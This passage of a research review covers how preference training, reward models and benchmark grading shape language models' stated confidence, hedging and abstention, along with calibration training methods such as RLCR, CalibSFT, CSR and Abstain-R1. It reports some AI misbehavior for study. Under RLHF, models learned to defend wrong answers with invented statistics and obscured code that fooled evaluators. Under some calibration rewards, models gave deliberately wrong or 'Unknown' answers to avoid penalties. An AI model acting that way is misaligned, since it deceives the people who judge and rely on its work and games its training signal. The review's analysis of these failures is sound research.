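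Early overconfidence also hurt players' later decisions. In one version of the game, the agent worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 questions, then used hedges correctly for the remaining 30. Players made the right decision only 86% of the time in the correctly hedged rounds. When the early errors were instead five needless hedges on right answers, players recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that a reward which prefers missing hedges to needless ones favors the more harmful error.

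### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models by changing it and leaving the response the same. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then gave each response a random confidence score that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse of the original pair. When the better response had a low confidence score and the worse response had a high one, the reward models rated the worse response higher much more often than without the confidence scores.

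Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely include explicit confidence scores. The reward models were therefore scoring an unfamiliar format, and the bias may not reflect anything raters wanted, but it can still affect any model trained on those rewards. On a test of everyday knowledge, two open models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training (RLHF for one, DPO for the other) and mostly high ones afterward. When Leng and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accuracy generally rose across six datasets, but calibration got worse and AUROC fell.

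Newer results support only part of this. In Moon's comparison, overconfidence also rose, but AUROC barely changed. The difference may come from how confidence was measured. If a model rates its confidence 9 or 10 on nearly every question, many right and wrong answers tie, and ties pull AUROC toward 0.5. Finer-grained confidence scores can all rise while keeping the same order, which leaves AUROC unchanged.

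Later writing sometimes states the raters' bias more strongly than the data support. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The pairs that Zhou and colleagues counted fit this claim, but plain answers beat confident ones in the same data. Preference training also doesn't always reduce caution. It made the Tülu 3 models abstain correctly more often, and it undid DeepSeekMath's losses on questions with no right option. The effect depends on which responses the preference data favor, and developers can choose data that favor abstention.

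### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether RLHF makes answers better or only makes them look better. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

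For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators, who tended to run a few simple tests, by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's judgments.

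| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

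After RLHF, the models were better at defending wrong answers. One supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The models had also invented evidence before RLHF, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and their arguments sometimes switched sides halfway through. After RLHF, their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

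Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with an oracle reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than with the original rewards. The same kind of training did much less harm when the reward depended on actual correctness, which shows that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading behavior. But rewarding right answers isn't enough to produce explanations that people can use. The oracle ignored the quality of the arguments in the reading task, and evaluators found them unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure.

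The raters worked under severe time pressure. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over three minutes to read, so raters with more time would probably catch more errors. The study also didn't measure hedging, because the models had to pick an answer. The study does show that training on raters' approval can teach a model to produce reasoning that only looks good, and that the raters may not notice.

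### Right-or-wrong grading

Test scores can discourage abstention without any rater being involved. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

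This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

Ordinary grading gives a wrong answer 0 points, the same as an abstention, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right, even if the guess is a random date for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an abstention could still score lower than an answer with invented facts.

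The reward in Zhang and colleagues' training experiments creates the same incentive, because it penalizes an abstention as heavily as a mistake. The incentive depends on the difference between the score for a mistake and the score for an abstention.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how accuracy scores can make a more reliable system look worse. In a test on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but the scores imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 44% of questions to 14%. Ranking models by accuracy would favor the version with about three times as many errors.

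The models were also told how the test would be scored. They abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, so they could adjust their criterion for answering without retraining, but they didn't adjust it enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to 3 points, all four frontier models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) had negative scores, and each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

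Claude Opus 4.5's results show that a developer can resist the pressure. When the model was given no scoring instructions, it got 37% of the questions right, and its results imply that it abstained on about a third. When it was told that abstaining earned nothing, it got 46% right. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly a quarter of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 55% of those it had answered. It therefore abstained mainly on questions where it was less reliable, even though abstaining lowered its overall accuracy. The researchers didn't equalize settings or costs across the models, so the results don't support a ranking.

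*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes two ways benchmarks can influence a model. Developers may select the version with the best scores, or they may train directly on benchmark questions with verifiable rewards. Training on such questions changes the model, while the effect of selection depends on how much weight a developer gives to leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy maximizes a score, but they do not establish how strongly that incentive shaped any released model. Some evaluations have already changed. Ravikumar describes an index that deducts one point for each wrong answer and gives credit for abstaining. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it.

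A general taste for careful language among raters is therefore unlikely to be why a post-trained model hedges more on factual questions than its base model did. More likely causes are training examples that demonstrate abstention, such as those in Tülu 3's data, and rewards for accurate confidence. The added hedges may still be misplaced, since a model can also copy careful phrases from examples. Raters may also welcome caution in some settings. The reward-model scores from Zhou and colleagues came from questions about capital cities, but a rater might well prefer a dosage answer that tells the dog's owner to check with the vet.

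### Moral advice without an answer key

In an answer about a capital city, "perhaps" means that the answer may be wrong, but in moral advice similar language can be part of the answer. If the school-bus driver's friend asks what to do, a good reply might acknowledge that breaking a confidence is serious before recommending it. Raters who penalize hedges on factual questions could therefore reward them in moral advice. A model could learn from such ratings to mention both sides of every dilemma without getting better at weighing them.

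In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including perceived virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

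A more demanding test compares a model's advice with an expert's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* builds on earlier findings that models can give high-quality ethical advice from a single prompt. In its pilot study, people with experience of ethical decisions compared the usefulness of GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style wouldn't drive the ratings.

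Matching the style makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show that a model reasons well. A model that imitates Appiah's thoughtful replies may copy their tone with or without the judgment behind them. These comparisons also include only post-trained models and human writers. Even a clear preference for GPT-4 wouldn't show that post-training improved its moral reasoning, because a base model given the same example might have done as well.

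High ratings still show that readers find the advice clear and useful, and that it usually contains considerations they recognize as relevant. A reply that mentions the children on the bus helps someone who has overlooked them. Experienced raters are also more likely to catch crude mistakes. But high ratings can't establish that the model gave each consideration the right weight, or that those considerations led to its recommendation.

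Agreement with an expert doesn't settle this either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored each option on four duties, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, and marked the best one. The program needed a single verdict for each case, so it couldn't learn from ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists do disagree about both general principles and particular cases. A model that matched Appiah perfectly would have learned one expert's judgment, which is valuable but doesn't establish which answers are correct.

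Persuasive advice can also be unreliable. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats giving the same advice on the same issue as a minimum requirement for a moral adviser. ChatGPT did not meet this requirement but still influenced people's judgments. A rater who reads only one reply can't detect this inconsistency, or the reversals that Cheung and colleagues found when they asked about refraining instead of acting.

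Wen and colleagues could show that approval no longer tracked correctness because their tasks had right answers. The same problem would be much harder to notice in moral advice. If raters reward advice that seems thoughtful, preference training will encourage a thoughtful tone whether or not the reasoning improves. Filtering training examples with a preference model will have the same effect. No one has measured the reward for moral hedges as directly as Zhou and colleagues measured it for factual ones, so this explanation of models' thoughtful tone is plausible but not established.

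## Experiments that train models to state how confident they are

Many factual questions, unlike requests for moral advice, have known answers, so a developer can score a model's stated confidence against the facts instead of relying on raters' taste in wording. Experiments of this kind have cut calibration error sharply, often by more than half. They have also improved discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but usually by much less.

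### A reward for right answers and accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For each question, the model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program then checks the answer and sets r to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

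R = r − (q − r)².

A right answer given with stated confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer scores −q². The squared term in each is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. A wrong answer therefore scores 0 at zero confidence and −1 at complete confidence.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

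The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20 and stating 30% earns 0.27. With the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average would be 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated.

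The reward needs both parts. If it included only the confidence term, a model could get the best possible score, 0, every time by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Calibration without judgment

The derivation assumes the model can work out p for each answer. But as Cacioli pointed out, a model can be well calibrated without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would be well calibrated if it stated 60% confidence in every answer.

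| Stated confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 80% on 60 answers (48 right), 30% on 40 answers (12 right) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

In the third row, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 56% of the time and the same confidence 38% of the time. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

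RLCR does reward this better separation. A calibrated model's average reward is the square of its accuracy plus the variance of its confidence, so a model gains by varying its confidence when some answers really are more likely to be correct than others. But in this example, an overconfident model gains 0.16 by lowering every score to 60%, and only 0.06 more by learning to tell its answers apart. A fall in calibration error may therefore come entirely from lowering every score, which is easier, so the AUROC figures are better evidence of judgment.

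### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments. The first used 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a reading test whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to vary how much evidence was missing. The second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. They compared RLCR with ordinary training on verifiable rewards, and tested each model on both the kind of question it was trained on and unfamiliar datasets.

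| Training questions | Model | Accuracy, familiar | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary rewards | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
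| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model almost always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its calibration error was 0.37, equal to the share of answers it got wrong, as it would be for a model that always claimed certainty. On familiar questions, its calibration error was lower than the base model's only because it got more of them right. On unfamiliar questions, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

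Training with RLCR on reading questions raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.68 on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Lowering confidence across the board, or assigning it without regard to the answer, could not have produced this gain. The result is still modest in absolute terms. The model would give a random wrong answer more confidence than a random right one about a third of the time, and its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21).

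Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, calibration error on familiar questions fell from 0.79 to 0.09, but AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.58. With Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.23 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. So most of the improvement on familiar questions was the kind the always-60% model could achieve. AUROC rose more on unfamiliar datasets, by 0.09 for OLMo and 0.12 for Qwen3.

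Much of the information behind these gains was available without RLCR. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the model with ordinary HotpotQA training gave to the tokens of its answer. On familiar questions, this average separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, although its calibration error was 0.36. So on these questions, RLCR mainly taught the model to report a distinction already present in its token probabilities. For mathematics, they fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether finished solutions were right. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with RLCR's 0.67, so RLCR's stated confidence did not fully reflect the evidence of correctness in the solutions.

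After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.60 for both token probabilities and the best of the separately trained classifiers. This is the best evidence that RLCR added more than a new way to report the same information, but it doesn't rule out that some other readout would have done better.

Prompting a model to analyze its uncertainty improved calibration much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues had the ordinarily trained model write this analysis before stating a confidence, as the RLCR model does, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets. The RLCR model's errors were 0.09 and 0.26 even without the analysis. The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the other model was never trained to state a confidence.

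Another test checked whether a model's confidence in competing answers was consistent. If a model gives several different answers to one question over repeated attempts, and only one can be right, its average confidence in each should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 100%, though by less than after ordinary training, because the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

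Before RLCR, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 better analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This helped on mathematics, where its AUROC reached 0.78, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped to 43.8% because it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this on non-mathematical questions brought accuracy back to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from how the model wrote its final answers rather than from lost knowledge.

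### Rewards that encourage deliberate mistakes

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied which rewards avoid the collapse that occurs when only confidence counts. They considered rewards that depend on the model's stated confidence, with one function for right answers and another for wrong ones. A safe pair of functions must meet three conditions. Higher stated confidence must earn more on right answers and less on wrong ones. The model must get the highest expected reward by stating its true probability of being right. When it does so, its expected reward must rise with that probability.

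These rewards turn out to be closely related to the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. Imagine that a model sits this exam at every threshold t at once, and that a stated confidence of q counts as answering wherever t is below q and abstaining everywhere else. Tan and colleagues prove that any weighted total of those scores, with positive weights, is safe as long as it stays finite. With the weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

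∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²,

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q².

This is exactly RLCR's reward, so a model trained with RLCR in effect learns to answer or abstain correctly at every penalty, with more weight on smaller penalties.

If the confidence penalty is too large, a model can earn more reward by giving wrong answers on purpose. With the penalty doubled, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The same problem occurs below about 65% with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the confidence stated in a wrong answer approaches 100%.

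Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with these rewards. The table gives accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on their own version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The easy HotpotQA questions still included both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the hard ones included neither.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
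|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 42% | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 51% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| RLCR with the confidence penalty doubled | 0% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Confidence penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unsafe rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up where it is least likely to succeed. But the theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to do this. On BigMath, another set of math problems, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a point even on hard problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time.

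Some of these models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That would look like good judgment on an abstention test, and it may well be the best reply to a hard HotpotQA question whose evidence is missing. But on an easy DeepMath problem that the model could have learned to solve, it is a way to avoid a penalty. Tan and colleagues leave open how a reward should treat questions that can't be answered. A model could say with full confidence that the information is missing, or it could guess with a confidence near zero.

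Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee good results either, because they describe the best strategy, which training may not find. One safe reward, which penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence, left accuracy on easy DeepMath problems at 33%, 20 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone.

Tan and colleagues also showed that developers can choose whether a model tends toward overconfidence or underconfidence. They built a range of safe rewards that differed in which of the two they penalized more, and in most cases the trained models shifted in the intended direction. They measured this tendency as accuracy minus average confidence. Like the criterion for abstention, this measure can change without any change in how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The always-60% model would score zero, the ideal value.

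### Confidence scores that cluster on a few values

A model can learn finer distinctions only if it uses more than a few confidence scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ten responses per mathematics question, sampled from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Each model gave most of its responses one of a few high scores, and gave fewer than 5% a score below 50%. Wrong answers showed the same pattern. Earlier preference training may contribute to this, since reward models tend to score confident responses higher.

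Reinforcement learning has trouble breaking the habit because it can reinforce only what the model already does. In the simple case that Wang and colleagues analyze, the push toward a given confidence value is

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 attempts and 40% in the other one. Stating 40% earns a much better reward, but training's push toward it is only about 0.003 because the model so rarely states it. If the model stated 40% half the time, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

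Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that calibration error fell during training, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that RLCR only shifts responses among a few commonly used confidence values until average confidence matches accuracy.

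Their benchmark results don't fully support this. Across eight mathematics tests, AUROC rose from 0.72 for the starting model to 0.82 after RLCR, so the model got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Clustering seems only to have limited that improvement.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right responses have a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, so the model doesn't learn to be too confident or too cautious overall.

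The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train the model to imitate the confidence in all the examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones, so that it can learn to express low confidence without learning to reason badly.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
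|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B as released) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

All the training used mathematics, so results on other subjects show what carried over. On those subjects, CalibSFT alone nearly halved calibration error, but AUROC fell by about 5 points. The model's confidence came much closer to its average accuracy but became a worse indicator of which answers were right, a decline that calibration error alone would not have shown.

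Adding RLCR corrected the loss, and the combination did best on every measure in the table. But on unfamiliar subjects, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's calibration error by 13 points and raised its AUROC by only 2. Wang and colleagues also tried CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods. In the most lopsided case, calibration error on unfamiliar subjects fell from 0.48 to 0.17, while AUROC rose by less than a point.

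CalibSFT appears to help the model recognize when an unfamiliar subject is difficult. Across the eight non-mathematical datasets, the correlation between RLCR's average confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73 with CalibSFT. Eight datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but the correlation rose with all five reinforcement learning methods. A model can get better at this without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a dataset, though both skills are useful.

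Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that models' stated confidence clustered on a few values, both before and after RLCR. The effective number of values, which accounts for how evenly the models used them, was below ten. Right and wrong answers often shared the same value, which lowered AUROC. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the confidence instead of having the model write a number. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a rare number. CREDO was the best calibrated of the methods they compared on mathematics and code.

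Damani and colleagues, by contrast, found that their RLCR model used the full range of confidence on HotpotQA. This may be because their main experiments started with a base model, while Wang and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model. RLCR also reduced calibration error less when Damani and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, as we would expect if earlier training had made high confidence harder to unlearn. The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs may also have helped by giving the model obvious reasons to vary its confidence.

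### Confidence from agreement between answers

A stated confidence can also be unstable. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with RLCR gave quite different confidence scores to responses with the same answer. Their alternative, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and treats agreement as confidence, so the model doesn't have to state one. With eight answers, confidence is 100% if all agree, 50% if they split evenly between two meanings, and 12.5% if all differ.

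A model with ordinary training can repeat the same mistake every time, so agreement among its answers isn't a reliable sign that they are correct. CSR adds a reward that teaches the model to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones. A right answer earns the share of the other answers that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. If five of eight answers are right, each right answer earns 4/7. The three wrong answers earn 5/7 each if they are identical and 1 each if they all differ.

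This reward can't replace the one for correctness, because if nearly every answer to a question is wrong, the model can score well by giving eight different wrong answers. Yu and colleagues therefore add it to the correctness reward, with a weight that starts low and grows during training.

Three models were trained on HotpotQA, and the results were averaged over that dataset and three others. For the starting models and CSR, confidence was measured by agreement; for RLCR, it was the number the model stated.

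| Model | ECE: start | RLCR | CSR | AUROC: start | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

CSR improved both measures for all three models. AUROC rose by between 8 and 21 points on HotpotQA, and by about 5 to 8 points on average on the three datasets not used in training. Accuracy was mostly close to that of ordinary training, but the Llama model scored almost 4 points lower on HotpotQA.

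For every model in the table, agreement among the starting model's answers, without any confidence training, separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's stated confidence did. This is a strong point in favor of elicitation, meaning better ways of extracting a model's existing uncertainty. The comparison isn't quite even, because agreement requires several answers to each question, while RLCR can state its confidence after one. Yu and colleagues also didn't report how well agreement would work for the RLCR models. But a developer who can sample repeatedly may be able to separate right answers from wrong ones better with a model that has had no confidence training than with one trained to state a number.

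CSR's gain is harder to classify. The model must be sensitive to some difference between right and wrong answers to give varying answers only when it is wrong, and that sensitivity extends to unfamiliar datasets. But a person who asks a question once sees no benefit, because the answer contains no hedge and the model's confidence can be seen only by sampling it repeatedly and comparing the results.

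### Hedges in words

Most people will read a model's sentences, not confidence scores, so a useful hedge has to change what the reader believes. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write text that enables readers to make calibrated predictions about related questions, a property they call linguistic calibration. They first fine-tuned the model to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs, such as an estimated percentage chance. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which assigned probabilities to possible answers to a question on the same topic after reading each paragraph. The model received a higher reward when the reader gave the right answer a high probability.

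The method is similar to RLCR, except that the reward depends on the reader's confidence rather than the model's stated confidence. The model loses reward if it flatly states a wrong date, because the reader becomes confident in the mistake, and also if it hedges a correct date, because the reader is less sure than necessary. Hedging every sentence is a poor strategy, like giving 60% confidence on every answer, because the reader can't tell which statements to trust. Band and colleagues found that their model was better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy, at similar accuracy, and that this carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

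This objective avoids reward models' general tendency to penalize hedges, because a hedge gains or loses reward only through its effect on a prediction. But it depends on the simulated reader. If that reader takes "probably" to mean 90% and most people take it to mean 70%, training will produce text calibrated for the wrong audience. Damani and colleagues describe LACIE, a method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), as training a speaker model on how confident a listener model judges it to be. On that description, LACIE has a similar structure and so a similar weakness.

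Words are also less precise than numbers for stating confidence. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to state its confidence as low, medium or high. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when it gave percentages. With CalibSFT training before RLCR, the figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Much of the difference is probably because three labels produce many ties. The labels still conveyed most of the information that the percentages did.

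A confidence score at the end of a response may not help if the response is worded too firmly. RLCR doesn't change how the answer is worded, and people tend to rely on a plain statement as much as on a confident one. A developer could have a program turn the score into a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", without further training. That works for a short answer with one claim, but in a longer reply, a single score can't show which claim is doubtful. The dog's owner needs to know whether the uncertainty concerns the dose or only the history of the drug. Tan and colleagues describe a method that has the model attach a score to each sentence and rewards each score according to whether that sentence is true. This addresses the problem but needs a reliable way to check every sentence.

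## Experiments that train models to recognize unanswerable questions

A confidence score helps a reader judge how far to trust an answer, but sometimes a model shouldn't answer at all. The question may be unanswerable as asked, for example when the dog's owner leaves out the dog's weight, or it may be answerable but the model doesn't know the answer. Training models to abstain in both situations usually increases correct abstentions. It often increases false abstentions too, and some reports omit these, so the evidence for better judgment is weaker than the gains in correct abstentions suggest.

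Where a report gives both rates, we can compute d′ and the criterion c. The formulas assume that the model's evidence that a question is unanswerable is normally distributed, with the same variance for answerable and unanswerable questions. If the variances differ, a change in the criterion alone can alter the computed d′, especially when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The criterion also depends on a benchmark's mix of examples, as Dong and colleagues point out, so values of c are comparable only within one test.

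### R-Tuning: labels from the model's own mistakes

In 2023, Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, which builds training labels by testing what the model already knows. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a version that samples 256 answers to each training question. The question keeps its reference answer if any sampled answer is right; otherwise, its label becomes "I don't know". Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to produce these labels.

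Every question in this training set has an answer, so the labels depend on what the model knows. A question about a minor poet's birthplace might have the label "I don't know" for a small model and the name of a town for a larger one. These labels teach a model the limits of its own knowledge, but they don't teach it to notice when a question has a false premise or leaves out a necessary quantity, such as an object's weight.

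The labels also set a very strict criterion for treating a question as unanswerable. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. If it does, the question keeps its reference answer, and the model is trained to answer a question that it nearly always gets wrong.

### Abstain-R1: rewards for saying what is missing

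Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, to recognize unanswerable questions. They used about 4,600 examples, roughly half of them unanswerable, from 12 of AbstentionBench's question sets. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning and the response for each example. When a question had no answer, the response had to abstain and then ask for the missing information or explain the problem.

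Reinforcement learning followed, on a set of mostly mathematical problems called SUM, in which answerable and unanswerable problems come in pairs. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Apart from a point for using the right format, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | +1 |
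| "I don't know" without it | −1 | +0.3 |

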